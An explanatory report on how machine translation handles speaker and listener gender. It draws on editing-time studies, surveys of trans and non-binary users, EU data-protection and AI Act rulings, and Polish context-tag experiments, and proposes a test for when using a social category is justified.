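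A score could instead take the speaker's preferred forms as an input. Gender accuracy already works this way, since it compares each word with a label and ignores the voice. Applying it to trans people, children and people with vocal impairments would require test recordings from them, together with the forms they want.

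## What errors and defaults cost the people being translated

Gender accuracy counts every wrong form as one error, whoever the speaker is, but the same error can harm some people much more than others. A woman who reads Italian can change "stanco" to "stanca" in seconds, while a woman who doesn't sends the message uncorrected. For a trans man, "stanca" may reveal that he is trans to a reader he has chosen not to tell.

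Researchers have seldom studied these harms directly. *What the Harm?* reviewed 105 papers on gender in machine translation and found only 24 that involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of these, people only judged the output. Five surveyed people who might be affected, and one worked with them on solutions. All five surveys dealt with non-binary language, so the best evidence about women comes from timing editors, not from asking women what a wrong form means to them.

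### The work of undoing a masculine default

In the timing experiment, 88 people corrected Google Translate's Italian, Spanish or German translations of English sentences. Of these, 74 were professional translators and 14 were Italian-speaking students from one high-school class. Some of the translators were volunteers from the European Commission, and the researchers hired the rest through an agency.

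Each set had 250 sentences. For each translation, one editor made it refer to women and a different editor made it refer to men. Everyone edited about 15 sentences for each gender, so a slow editor added time to both totals.

| Editors and language | Sentences | Minutes, feminine | Minutes, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian | Biographies, gender stated in English | 178 | 131 | 142 | 83 |
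| Professionals, Italian | First person, gender not stated | 153 | 87 | 226 | 58 |
| Professionals, Italian | Biographies, gender not stated | 158 | 57 | 243 | 70 |
| Professionals, Spanish | Biographies, gender not stated | 133 | 73 | 242 | 93 |
| Professionals, German | Biographies, gender not stated | 132 | 30 | 228 | 40 |
| Students, Italian | Biographies, gender not stated | 128 | 29 | 242 | 38 |

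On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long to correct and needed a little over three times as many edits (four times, according to the paper's introduction). Even when the English contained a clue such as "she", the feminine versions took 36% longer. The students' figures isolate the effect of gender best, because the students corrected almost nothing else.

The first-person sentences, which are the closest to "I was tired", took about 37 seconds each in the feminine and 21 in the masculine. At that rate, a woman translating a ten-sentence cover letter would lose less than three minutes. That is not much time, but she would lose it every time, and only if she knew enough Italian to find the errors.

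The gap would be smaller in ordinary text, because every sentence in the experiment needed a gendered form. For the first-person set, the researchers also kept only sentences where Google's output contained at least one of the expected gendered words, which excluded many harmless paraphrases. The editors were not translating texts about themselves, and the instructions specified which gender to use. Someone not looking for wrong endings could easily miss them.

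The researchers also estimated the cost in money. Some agencies pay translators according to how much they edit. In the price list the researchers used, translators get 35% of the full rate for up to 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for 10 to 20. The three Italian sets edited by professionals averaged 10.92 edits per 100 words in the feminine and 4.60 in the masculine, so a text of 5,629 words would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine.

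The whole €25 difference comes from crossing the threshold of 10 edits per 100 words. Two of the three sets, including the first-person one, had about eight edits per 100 words in the feminine. If an agency priced those two separately, both genders would cost the same. Under a flat rate per word, the customer would pay the same for either gender and the translator would do the extra work unpaid. The time difference is much firmer evidence than these prices, which nobody charged.

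### Why automatic scores missed the extra work

*What the Harm?* also tested whether automatic scores reflect this effort. The researchers scored each of Google's translations against a feminine and a masculine reference and used the difference to measure bias. BLEU was lower for the feminine reference in every set, which is the correct direction. But across individual sentences, the BLEU difference had a correlation of only −0.19 with the difference in edits and −0.18 with the difference in time, where −1 would be a perfect match. COMET's correlations were no stronger, at −0.12 and −0.17.

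The paper partly explains this by noting that COMET scores hardly change when a word's ending does, and that a small edit can take a lot of thought. Neither point explains why BLEU and the number of edits agree so poorly, since both count changed words. One likely reason is that BLEU compares the output with somebody else's translation. Suppose Google's output has "stanco" (tired) and the two references have "esausto" and "esausta" (exhausted). "Stanco" matches neither, so the BLEU difference is zero, but an editor working on the feminine version still has to change the ending. Gender accuracy, which the comparison did not include, would skip this word.

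### What trans people said about automatic gender recognition

Editing time can't measure how an uncorrected error affects the person being translated. In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people by phone, several of them non-binary, about software that infers gender from images, video or audio. They recruited participants through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centres. Three of the 13 worked in technology.

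All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for users. Seven thought misgendering by a machine (using gendered terms that the person doesn't accept) would be worse than misgendering by a human. Some of them said a person can be corrected, and others said software seems objective, so its error would feel more authoritative. Three thought it would be about as bad, and the other three thought it would be less bad, mostly because they would blame the technology or see no intention behind it.

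Two participants said that people usually gendered them correctly in person but sometimes got it wrong on the phone or in voice chat. A system that translates calls also has only the voice as evidence of gender.

The participants were judging imagined uses in advertising, security and robotics, not translation, and none had experienced the technology. The seven-to-three split among 13 people is weak evidence of how common each view is, but their reasons apply to any system that guesses gender.

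The interviews did not compare guessing gender from the voice with defaulting to masculine forms. Guessing helps most women, but a trans woman with a deep voice gets the masculine "stanco" ("tired") either way. Guessing is worse than the default for people who use masculine forms but whose voices the system classifies as female, including some trans men and boys, because the default gives them the correct forms.

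With masculine defaults of around 85%, like those Manna and colleagues measured, guessing a speaker's gender causes far fewer errors than keeping the default. But some errors are more serious than others. One person interviewed by Hamidi and colleagues feared that a wrong label could out someone as trans and endanger their job or physical safety. A feminine ending could do that to a trans man whose colleagues don't know he is trans. There seems to be no research on how many ordinary errors one such outcome should outweigh.

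### What non-binary people expect from translation

A person who accepts neither masculine nor feminine forms gets a wrong word whether the system guesses or uses its default. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed 19 non-binary people about such problems. The researchers used social media and mailing lists to recruit people who already knew something about AI. All but two respondents were white, and most came from North America or Western Europe.

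The respondents tried Google Translate and two other language tools, one that finds names in a text and one that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Seventeen of the 19 could think of bad outcomes from translation. Of the 17 who rated how badly translation could misrepresent or demean non-binary people, 11 chose 4 or 5 out of 5, where 5 meant that it "significantly hinders lives". Respondents ranked translation as the most harmful tool more often than they did either of the others.

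The questionnaire may have influenced that ranking. Its introduction to translation said that these systems can impose the wrong pronouns and misgender people, while the introductions to the other two tools mentioned no harms.

Some of the respondents' examples were real, such as Google Translate turning the French for "she and her wife got married yesterday" into "she and his wife got married yesterday". The most serious ones were hypothetical, such as a clinic prescribing a drug without asking about pregnancy because a translation used masculine terms, or a visa being refused because of mistranslated evidence. The survey was about what could happen, so it can't show how often these errors and harms occur.

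Nearly a third of the respondents used more than one set of pronouns, and some used different ones in other languages, so knowing that a speaker is non-binary isn't enough to determine which forms a translation should use.

### Pronouns that systems don't recognise

Some people use neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ey". In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate 164 English sentences with various pronouns into Danish, French, German, Italian and Farsi, which DeepL didn't offer. Native speakers then checked the translations.

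The systems copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged about 58% of the time. When they translated these pronouns instead, 56% of the results were gendered pronouns. Only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. When translating from Danish into English, the systems turned the neutral pronoun "hen" into "he" in about 72% of cases and never into "they".

These scores are out of date. There is newer evidence for English, but there seems to be no recent test of neopronouns in translation. In an earlier English test, language models from before 2023 had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone whose pronouns had been stated. They were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the test to five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, and found clear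 improvement, especially for "he", "she" and "they", but still inconsistent results for neopronouns. Stronger models have since replaced these five too.

People's preferences about translation probably change more slowly than the capabilities of translation systems. Lauscher and colleagues also surveyed 44 people (49 according to the paper's introduction), after a pilot with 149. They recruited through Queer in AI and local groups such as Transgender Network Switzerland. Participants could choose more than one way of handling their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular choice was a target-language pronoun that matches the person's identity, but many preferred wording that avoids gender, and there was no consensus.

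German speakers translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" in at least four ways. Some repeated Liam's name, while others dropped the pronoun, wrote "die Person" (the person) or used the neopronoun "dey". Any single neutral default would therefore disappoint some of the people it is meant for. The researchers recommend letting users choose and, where that isn't possible, avoiding gendered wording.

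These answers apply only partly to translating what people say about themselves, since a sentence like "I was tired" contains no third-person pronoun. Some participants gave a neutral pronoun in English but only a gendered one, such as "er" (he), in their native language. A system with access to the "they" in someone's English profile still has to ask which Italian ending that person wants. Both surveys mainly reached people already involved in queer or AI communities, who may have stronger views on pronouns than other people.

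### What users of speech translation have been asked

In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the experience of speaking through a translation system. They used Prolific, a research recruitment website, to recruit 174 English speakers who were white Americans, Black Americans or native speakers of Hindi. They selected only people registered as "Man" or "Woman".

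Each speaker read out short requests, for example to a pharmacy or a hotel, and one of four systems translated them into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered questions about the translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers. The original speakers rated their satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the translation before and after seeing the marks. Average ratings fell in all three groups after they saw the marks, to 3.87 out of 5 for white Americans, 3.48 for Black Americans and 3.35 for Hindi speakers.

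A system could do well on this test while getting every gendered form wrong. The speakers didn't know Portuguese, so a woman could not tell if the system described her as "cansado" (tired, masculine) instead of "cansada". The questions covered the main content of the request, such as names and quantities, which a listener can understand even when the gendered endings are wrong. None of the rating statements covered gendered forms or whether a system may infer the speaker's gender.

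No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether users of live translation consent to gender personalisation or are satisfied with it. Bansal and colleagues evaluated their three-mode system on recorded test sentences and did not ask speakers. Researchers could measure this with a small addition to the procedure of Attanasio and colleagues. After each translation, they could tell speakers which forms the system had used for them and how it had chosen those forms, then ask separately whether they accept the forms and whether they accept the method.

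## How to justify using gender or any other social category

A developer or researcher has to decide whether to use gender at all before building a translation system, and so before speakers can judge its forms and methods. Writing about this decision in language research, Larson argues that anyone who uses gender as a variable needs a reason, and should explain what they mean by it and how they assigned it. Larson doesn't defend one theory of gender. Much of the advice also applies to products.

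### Three views of gender and four guidelines

Larson describes three views of gender, each useful for different questions. The folk view is the two-value model that Devinney and colleagues found that most methods use. It can suit a study of how people's language relates to their own ideas about their gender. In the performative view, gender consists of behaviour, including speech, that follows social norms and reinforces them. This view could suit a study of how transgender communities use language to resist the folk view.

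The remaining view comes from social psychology, where researchers measure how closely a person's traits match those associated with men or women. The Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from 1974, counts self-reliance and athleticism as masculine and loyalty and sympathy as feminine. Such tests become outdated as gender roles change. Larson cites a 1997 analysis in which women's masculinity scores on the unchanged questionnaire had risen steadily over 15 years.

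Someone who holds the folk view might expect a single gender label to tell a translator which grammatical endings and which style to use for a speaker. On the performative view, a woman may speak differently to her boss and to her sister, so a fixed label is a poor guide to her style. On the trait view, gender may not be the relevant variable. If "je crois" sounds more confident than "je pense", a translator choosing between them needs to know how confident the speaker is.

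Larson recommends four guidelines:

1. State the theory of gender behind the study.
2. Avoid using gender unless the research question requires it.
3. Explain how the study assigned gender labels.
4. Respect the difficulties people may have in stating their gender.

One of Larson's examples shows why it matters how researchers assign gender labels. Rao and colleagues (2010) looked for women and men on Twitter starting from sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for each sex, then tried to predict those users' gender from their tweets. This search favours people who fit the expected pattern, so the predictions may look more accurate than they would for other users.

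Larson considers people's own statements of their gender the gold standard, but asking for them is difficult. A form with two options excludes some people, an "other" option can feel insulting, and a long list may draw attention to the question and affect the answers. In an earlier study, Larson used an open text box and received eight different labels. He grouped answers such as "Fem" and "Female" as "Gender F", and answers such as "Cis Male" and "Masculine" as "Gender M". He admits that the result was still binary, but readers can see the grouping and object to it.

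A reviewer of the paper objected that avoiding gender might discourage people from checking their systems for bias. This is a serious problem in translation, where researchers need gender labels to measure how much worse a system does on feminine forms. Larson replied that checking for bias makes gender a necessary variable, so the guideline permits it, provided researchers follow the other guidelines from the start.

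The reply works for a planned check but less well for a bias that nobody suspects. Larson also advises researchers not to collect gender just because they wonder whether women responded differently from men, but such curiosity sometimes reveals a problem. A company can avoid this conflict by deciding in advance to test every new system on women's and men's speech, which makes the check a stated purpose.

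### Shaping output, auditing quality and answering a research question

Larson's reply shows that gender can be necessary for one purpose but not for another. Translation involves at least three purposes, and each requires different information.

A system that shapes a translation needs the right form for one person at the moment it translates, not a theory of how women speak. A company that audits quality needs labels for the people in its test, but not for its customers. It could pay 200 volunteers to record sentences and state their preferred forms, without asking its users anything. Researchers who want to know, for example, whether translation makes authors sound more male need labels that fit their theory, and they may need more than two.

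A good reason for one of these uses doesn't justify the others. Occhipinti and colleagues needed race and education labels to find that language models matched some groups' ratings better than others'. That finding is a reason to keep testing by race, but it doesn't justify telling a translation model that a speaker is Black, especially since profiles of that kind often made the match worse.

### What EU law treats as necessary

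The advice to avoid unnecessary variables has a legal counterpart in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this principle to gender in *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés* (2025).

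SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021, partly because companies customarily address customers by title. Mousse then challenged the rejection before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

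SNCF Connect could not rely on its customers' consent or on a legal duty, so the CJEU considered two other grounds. One was that the company needed the title to perform its contract. The court accepted that selling a ticket involves writing to the customer, and that this can include being polite. But using a title must be "objectively indispensable" to the contract (CJEU press release, *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025), and it isn't, because the company can use a polite greeting that doesn't depend on gender.

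The other ground was the company's legitimate interests, such as marketing. Here too, data is unnecessary if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as well by less intrusive means. The court thought first names and surnames would probably be enough to personalise a message, but left the final assessment to the French court.

The CJEU also rejected three further arguments:

- SNCF Connect said it needed to know customers' gender for night trains with carriages reserved for one gender, and for helping disabled passengers. The court replied that it could ask only the customers who wanted those services.
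- The company and the French government appealed to social custom. The court replied that the GDPR's rule on legitimate interests doesn't mention custom, and that a generic greeting can respect custom anyway.
- The CNIL pointed out that customers could object later. The court held that a right to object can't help to show that the processing was necessary, because the processing must be lawful before that right applies.

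The case then returned to France, where on 31 July 2025 the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's rejection of the complaint (*Association Mousse*). The court said that the GDPR does not in itself forbid companies to process titles. Many customers probably expect to see "Madame" or "Monsieur", but SNCF Connect could have met that expectation with an optional field.

### What carries over to translation

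Neither court considered translation. A railway can leave out "Madame" and still write correct French, but a translator can't leave the ending off "heureuse". A person's preferred form can therefore be necessary for a translation, even though a title isn't necessary for a train ticket.

How often using gender is necessary depends on how often a neutral wording would work as well. "Siento enojo" would often do for "I am angry", but the neutral version of "I am angry with the lawyer" is stiff and not as good. The CJEU asks for an alternative that works as well, so an awkward paraphrase is not enough. If it were, no gendered form would ever be necessary.

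The court's answer about night trains suggests asking for a user's gender only when a translation depends on it. Someone who translates only into Finnish has no reason to state a gender. If a user translates into French, the system could ask the first time a sentence needs a gendered form, rather than when the user creates an account.

An optional field is harder to offer in machine translation than in ticket booking. A customer who leaves the title blank still gets a valid ticket, but a user who doesn't specify a grammatical gender may get masculine forms by default. Declining to answer is a real option only if the system can then use neutral wording or show both forms.

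Suppose a company relies on its legitimate interests to guess every speaker's gender from their voice, and lets users turn this off in the settings. By the court's reasoning on later objections, the off switch would not help to show that guessing was necessary. The company would still have to explain why it couldn't ask speakers instead.

Gendered style would probably be the hardest use to defend as necessary. The CJEU relied on an earlier ruling that personalised content isn't necessary if a company can offer an equivalent service without it. A translation that follows the speaker's own words, without adjusting them towards the average for women, seems at least equivalent. A user could still ask for gendered style, and consent is a separate legal ground that the CJEU didn't examine in this case. But the user can't consent on behalf of the lawyer mentioned in the sentence.

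### The AI Act and guessing gender from a voice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on data about their bodies or behaviour. These rules could affect a system that uses a speaker's voice to choose between "stanco" and "stanca".

The strictest rule bans certain systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, but gender isn't on the list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only to systems that meet five conditions at once. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to a timeline by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

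Other biometric categorisation systems can count as "high-risk" if they are intended to categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes". These attributes could include gender, because sex is a protected characteristic in EU equality law. High-risk status brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that lawmakers postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They did not postpone the Act's duty to tell people when a biometric categorisation system is operating on them, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

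It is unclear whether any of this covers translation. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes systems that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A company could argue that choosing an Italian ending is ancillary to translation. It would be harder to show that using the voice is strictly necessary, since an app can ask its user instead. The rules seem most likely to matter for a system with a separate component that labels each voice male or female. They apply less clearly to a direct system that never produces such a label, even if its translations depend on the voice in the same way.

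The law treats auditing differently. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. It allows companies to use especially sensitive personal data for this purpose in exceptional cases, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Companies must also record why they needed the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

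The GDPR's list of especially sensitive data includes ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender. The permission to hold such data to find a bias therefore matters more for an audit by ethnic origin than for one that compares women's and men's forms. It also fits Larson's reply to the reviewer, because it does not let a company keep the data to personalise its translations.

### What four facts changed in Polish translations

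Legal necessity depends partly on how much a translation improves when the system has the information. Vincent, Barrault and Scarton (2022), in *Controlling Extra-Textual Attributes about Dialogue Participants*, measured this for English film and television dialogue translated into Polish. They gave the system up to four facts: the speaker's gender, the listener's gender, the number of listeners and the formality of the conversation.

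Polish often requires several of these at once. "Are you blind?" becomes "Jesteście ślepi?" when the speaker addresses a group of men informally. To a mixed group in a formal setting, it becomes "Są państwo ślepi?", with a different verb form and a polite word for "you". One English sentence in the paper has 18 plausible Polish translations, depending on the situation.

The researchers trained a network on ordinary translations, then compared nine ways of giving it the facts. Adding tags to the English sentence was the most reliable. They measured agreement as the share of translations that showed the correct value, counting only translations that showed a value.

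| Information supplied | Correct agreement | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 23.1 |
| One fact | 99.0% | 25.5 |
| All known facts | 99.4% | 29.2 |

These gains are large, but gender accounts for only part of them. The Polish also changes depending on whether "you" means one person or several, and whether the speaker is being formal or informal. The test set contains only sentences whose Polish translation shows at least one of the four facts, compared with about 34% of sentences in the full corpus. The average gain across ordinary dialogue would therefore be smaller.

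Vincent and colleagues also checked whether the tags changed sentences that didn't need them. They wanted their systems to avoid such changes, which they call "behavioural agreement", meaning that gender affects word choice instead of grammar. They translated 1,000 sentences whose translations should not depend on any of the facts, once with a set of facts and once with the opposite set. They then compared the two outputs with chrF++, a score based on shared letters and words, on which identical translations get 100.

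The best system scored 95.9, so the tags still made a small difference where they should have made none. A version with tags on both the English and Polish sides scored 82.7. Vincent and colleagues reversed all the facts together, so we can't tell from their result how much of the change came from gender.

One of the nine methods shows how an unnecessary label can damage a translation. Given a single fact, it achieved 100% agreement, but its BLEU score fell below that of the system given no facts. It had learned to insert words that display the fact. For example, it sometimes translated "you" as "I" to show the speaker's gender.

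The training data also shows that a translator often doesn't need to know the listener's gender. By the paper's counts, about 1.75 million sentences mark something about the listener, but roughly 39% of these don't mark gender. For example, "You need to leave", said informally to several people, is "Musicie wyjść" whether they are women or men, so the system needs to know only that there are several of them.

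The tags helped some people less than others. They brought no significant improvement for groups of women addressed formally, probably because the training data had only about 700 such sentences. Vincent and colleagues left out non-binary people because the researchers lacked data on them and Polish speakers have not agreed on forms for them.

### A test for any social category

None of these sources offers a complete test for translation, but together they provide the parts of one. The six questions below combine Larson's guidelines, the reasoning in the *Mousse* case and the measurements from Polish:

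1. **Does the target language require the information?** This applies sentence by sentence. French needs the speaker's form for "heureuse" but not for "je pense".
2. **Does the information change the output?** It should change the words that depend on it and leave the others alone.
3. **Would a narrower variable do?** "Feminine forms for 'I' in French" reveals less about a person than "female".
4. **Who supplies it?** The best source is the person it describes. A guess from a name or voice needs a stronger justification.
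5. **Who is left out?** This includes people for whom no value is right and people for whom the system has too little data.
6. **Can the person refuse?** Someone who refuses should still get a usable translation, and not just the masculine default.

The answers to the other questions determine how to collect and use information that the language requires. If the language doesn't require the information, the best remaining justification for using it is that the person wants the system to do so.

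The table applies the test to speaker gender in two languages and to five other kinds of information. The Polish experiment provides measurements for listener gender, number and formality. The answers for age and region are based on how the languages work, not on similar experiments.

| Information | Required? | What should change? | Narrower variable | Best source | Who may be left out? | Can the person refuse? |
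|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker gender, French | In some sentences | Endings, as in "heureuse" | Preferred form for "I" | The speaker | People who use neither form | Yes, if the system can use neutral wording or show both forms |
| Speaker gender, Finnish | No | Nothing | None needed | Nobody | People unlike their group's average, if the system adapts style | The system has no reason to ask |
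| Listener gender | Often in Arabic, sometimes in French and Polish | Verbs, adjectives or polite pronouns | Preferred form for "you" | The listener, though usually the user decides | People who use neither form | Rarely, because nobody asks them |
| Number of listeners | Often in French and Polish | Pronouns and verbs | One or several | The user or a list of recipients | Pairs, in languages such as Slovene with a separate form for two | Yes, but there is little reason to |
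| Formality | Often in German and Japanese | Pronouns, verbs and sometimes other words | How these two people address each other | The user | People who need a level the system doesn't offer | Yes, with a polite default |
| Age | Rarely, but it matters in Vietnamese | Words for "I" and "you" | Older or younger than the listener | The user | People who dislike terms tied to age | Often, with more neutral terms |
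| Region or dialect | The reader's variety, not the speaker's origin | Vocabulary, spelling and some grammar | Target variety, such as Brazilian Portuguese | The reader or user | Speakers of varieties the system doesn't offer | Yes, with a standard variety |

The French and Finnish rows show why a company can't justify using speaker gender once for all languages. Finnish has no forms that depend on the speaker's gender, and the gender tag that Vanmassenhove and colleagues added lowered the Finnish BLEU score. A translation app that asks for gender because some of its languages need it should ignore the answer when it translates into Finnish.

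The listener's gender is harder to obtain fairly than the speaker's, because the user normally supplies it and the listener may not find out until the message arrives. In a long correspondence, the listener's emails may show which gendered forms they use for themselves.

Formality is easier to justify because it describes a relationship rather than an identity. According to IWSLT's *Special Task on Formality Control for Spoken Language Translation*, languages such as German, Italian and Russian mark it mainly with pronouns for "you" or matching verb forms. In Japanese, formality can also affect nouns, adjectives and sentence length. A user can say "we are on first-name terms" without giving anyone's age or job. *MTCue* (2023) describes a system that accepts such facts as ordinary sentences instead of tags.

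Age usually stands in for something more specific. A Vietnamese speaker may call herself "em" when talking to someone a little older, and use a different word with someone younger. The translator needs to know which of them is older, but doesn't need either person's date of birth. French has no such requirement, so a translator into French could use age only to guess at the user's style, which has the same problems as guessing it from gender.

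When a system personalises by region, it usually needs to know which variety the reader wants. A train is "trem" in Brazil and "comboio" in Portugal, and a reader can choose between the two varieties without saying where they were born. A speaker's dialect matters for understanding what they said, and a company should test whether its system understands some dialects worse than others. Carrying the dialect into the translation is much harder to justify. Portuguese has no equivalent of a Yorkshire accent, so a system would have to use the dialect of a Portuguese region whose speakers are assumed to be similar, and readers would then associate the speaker with the wrong place.
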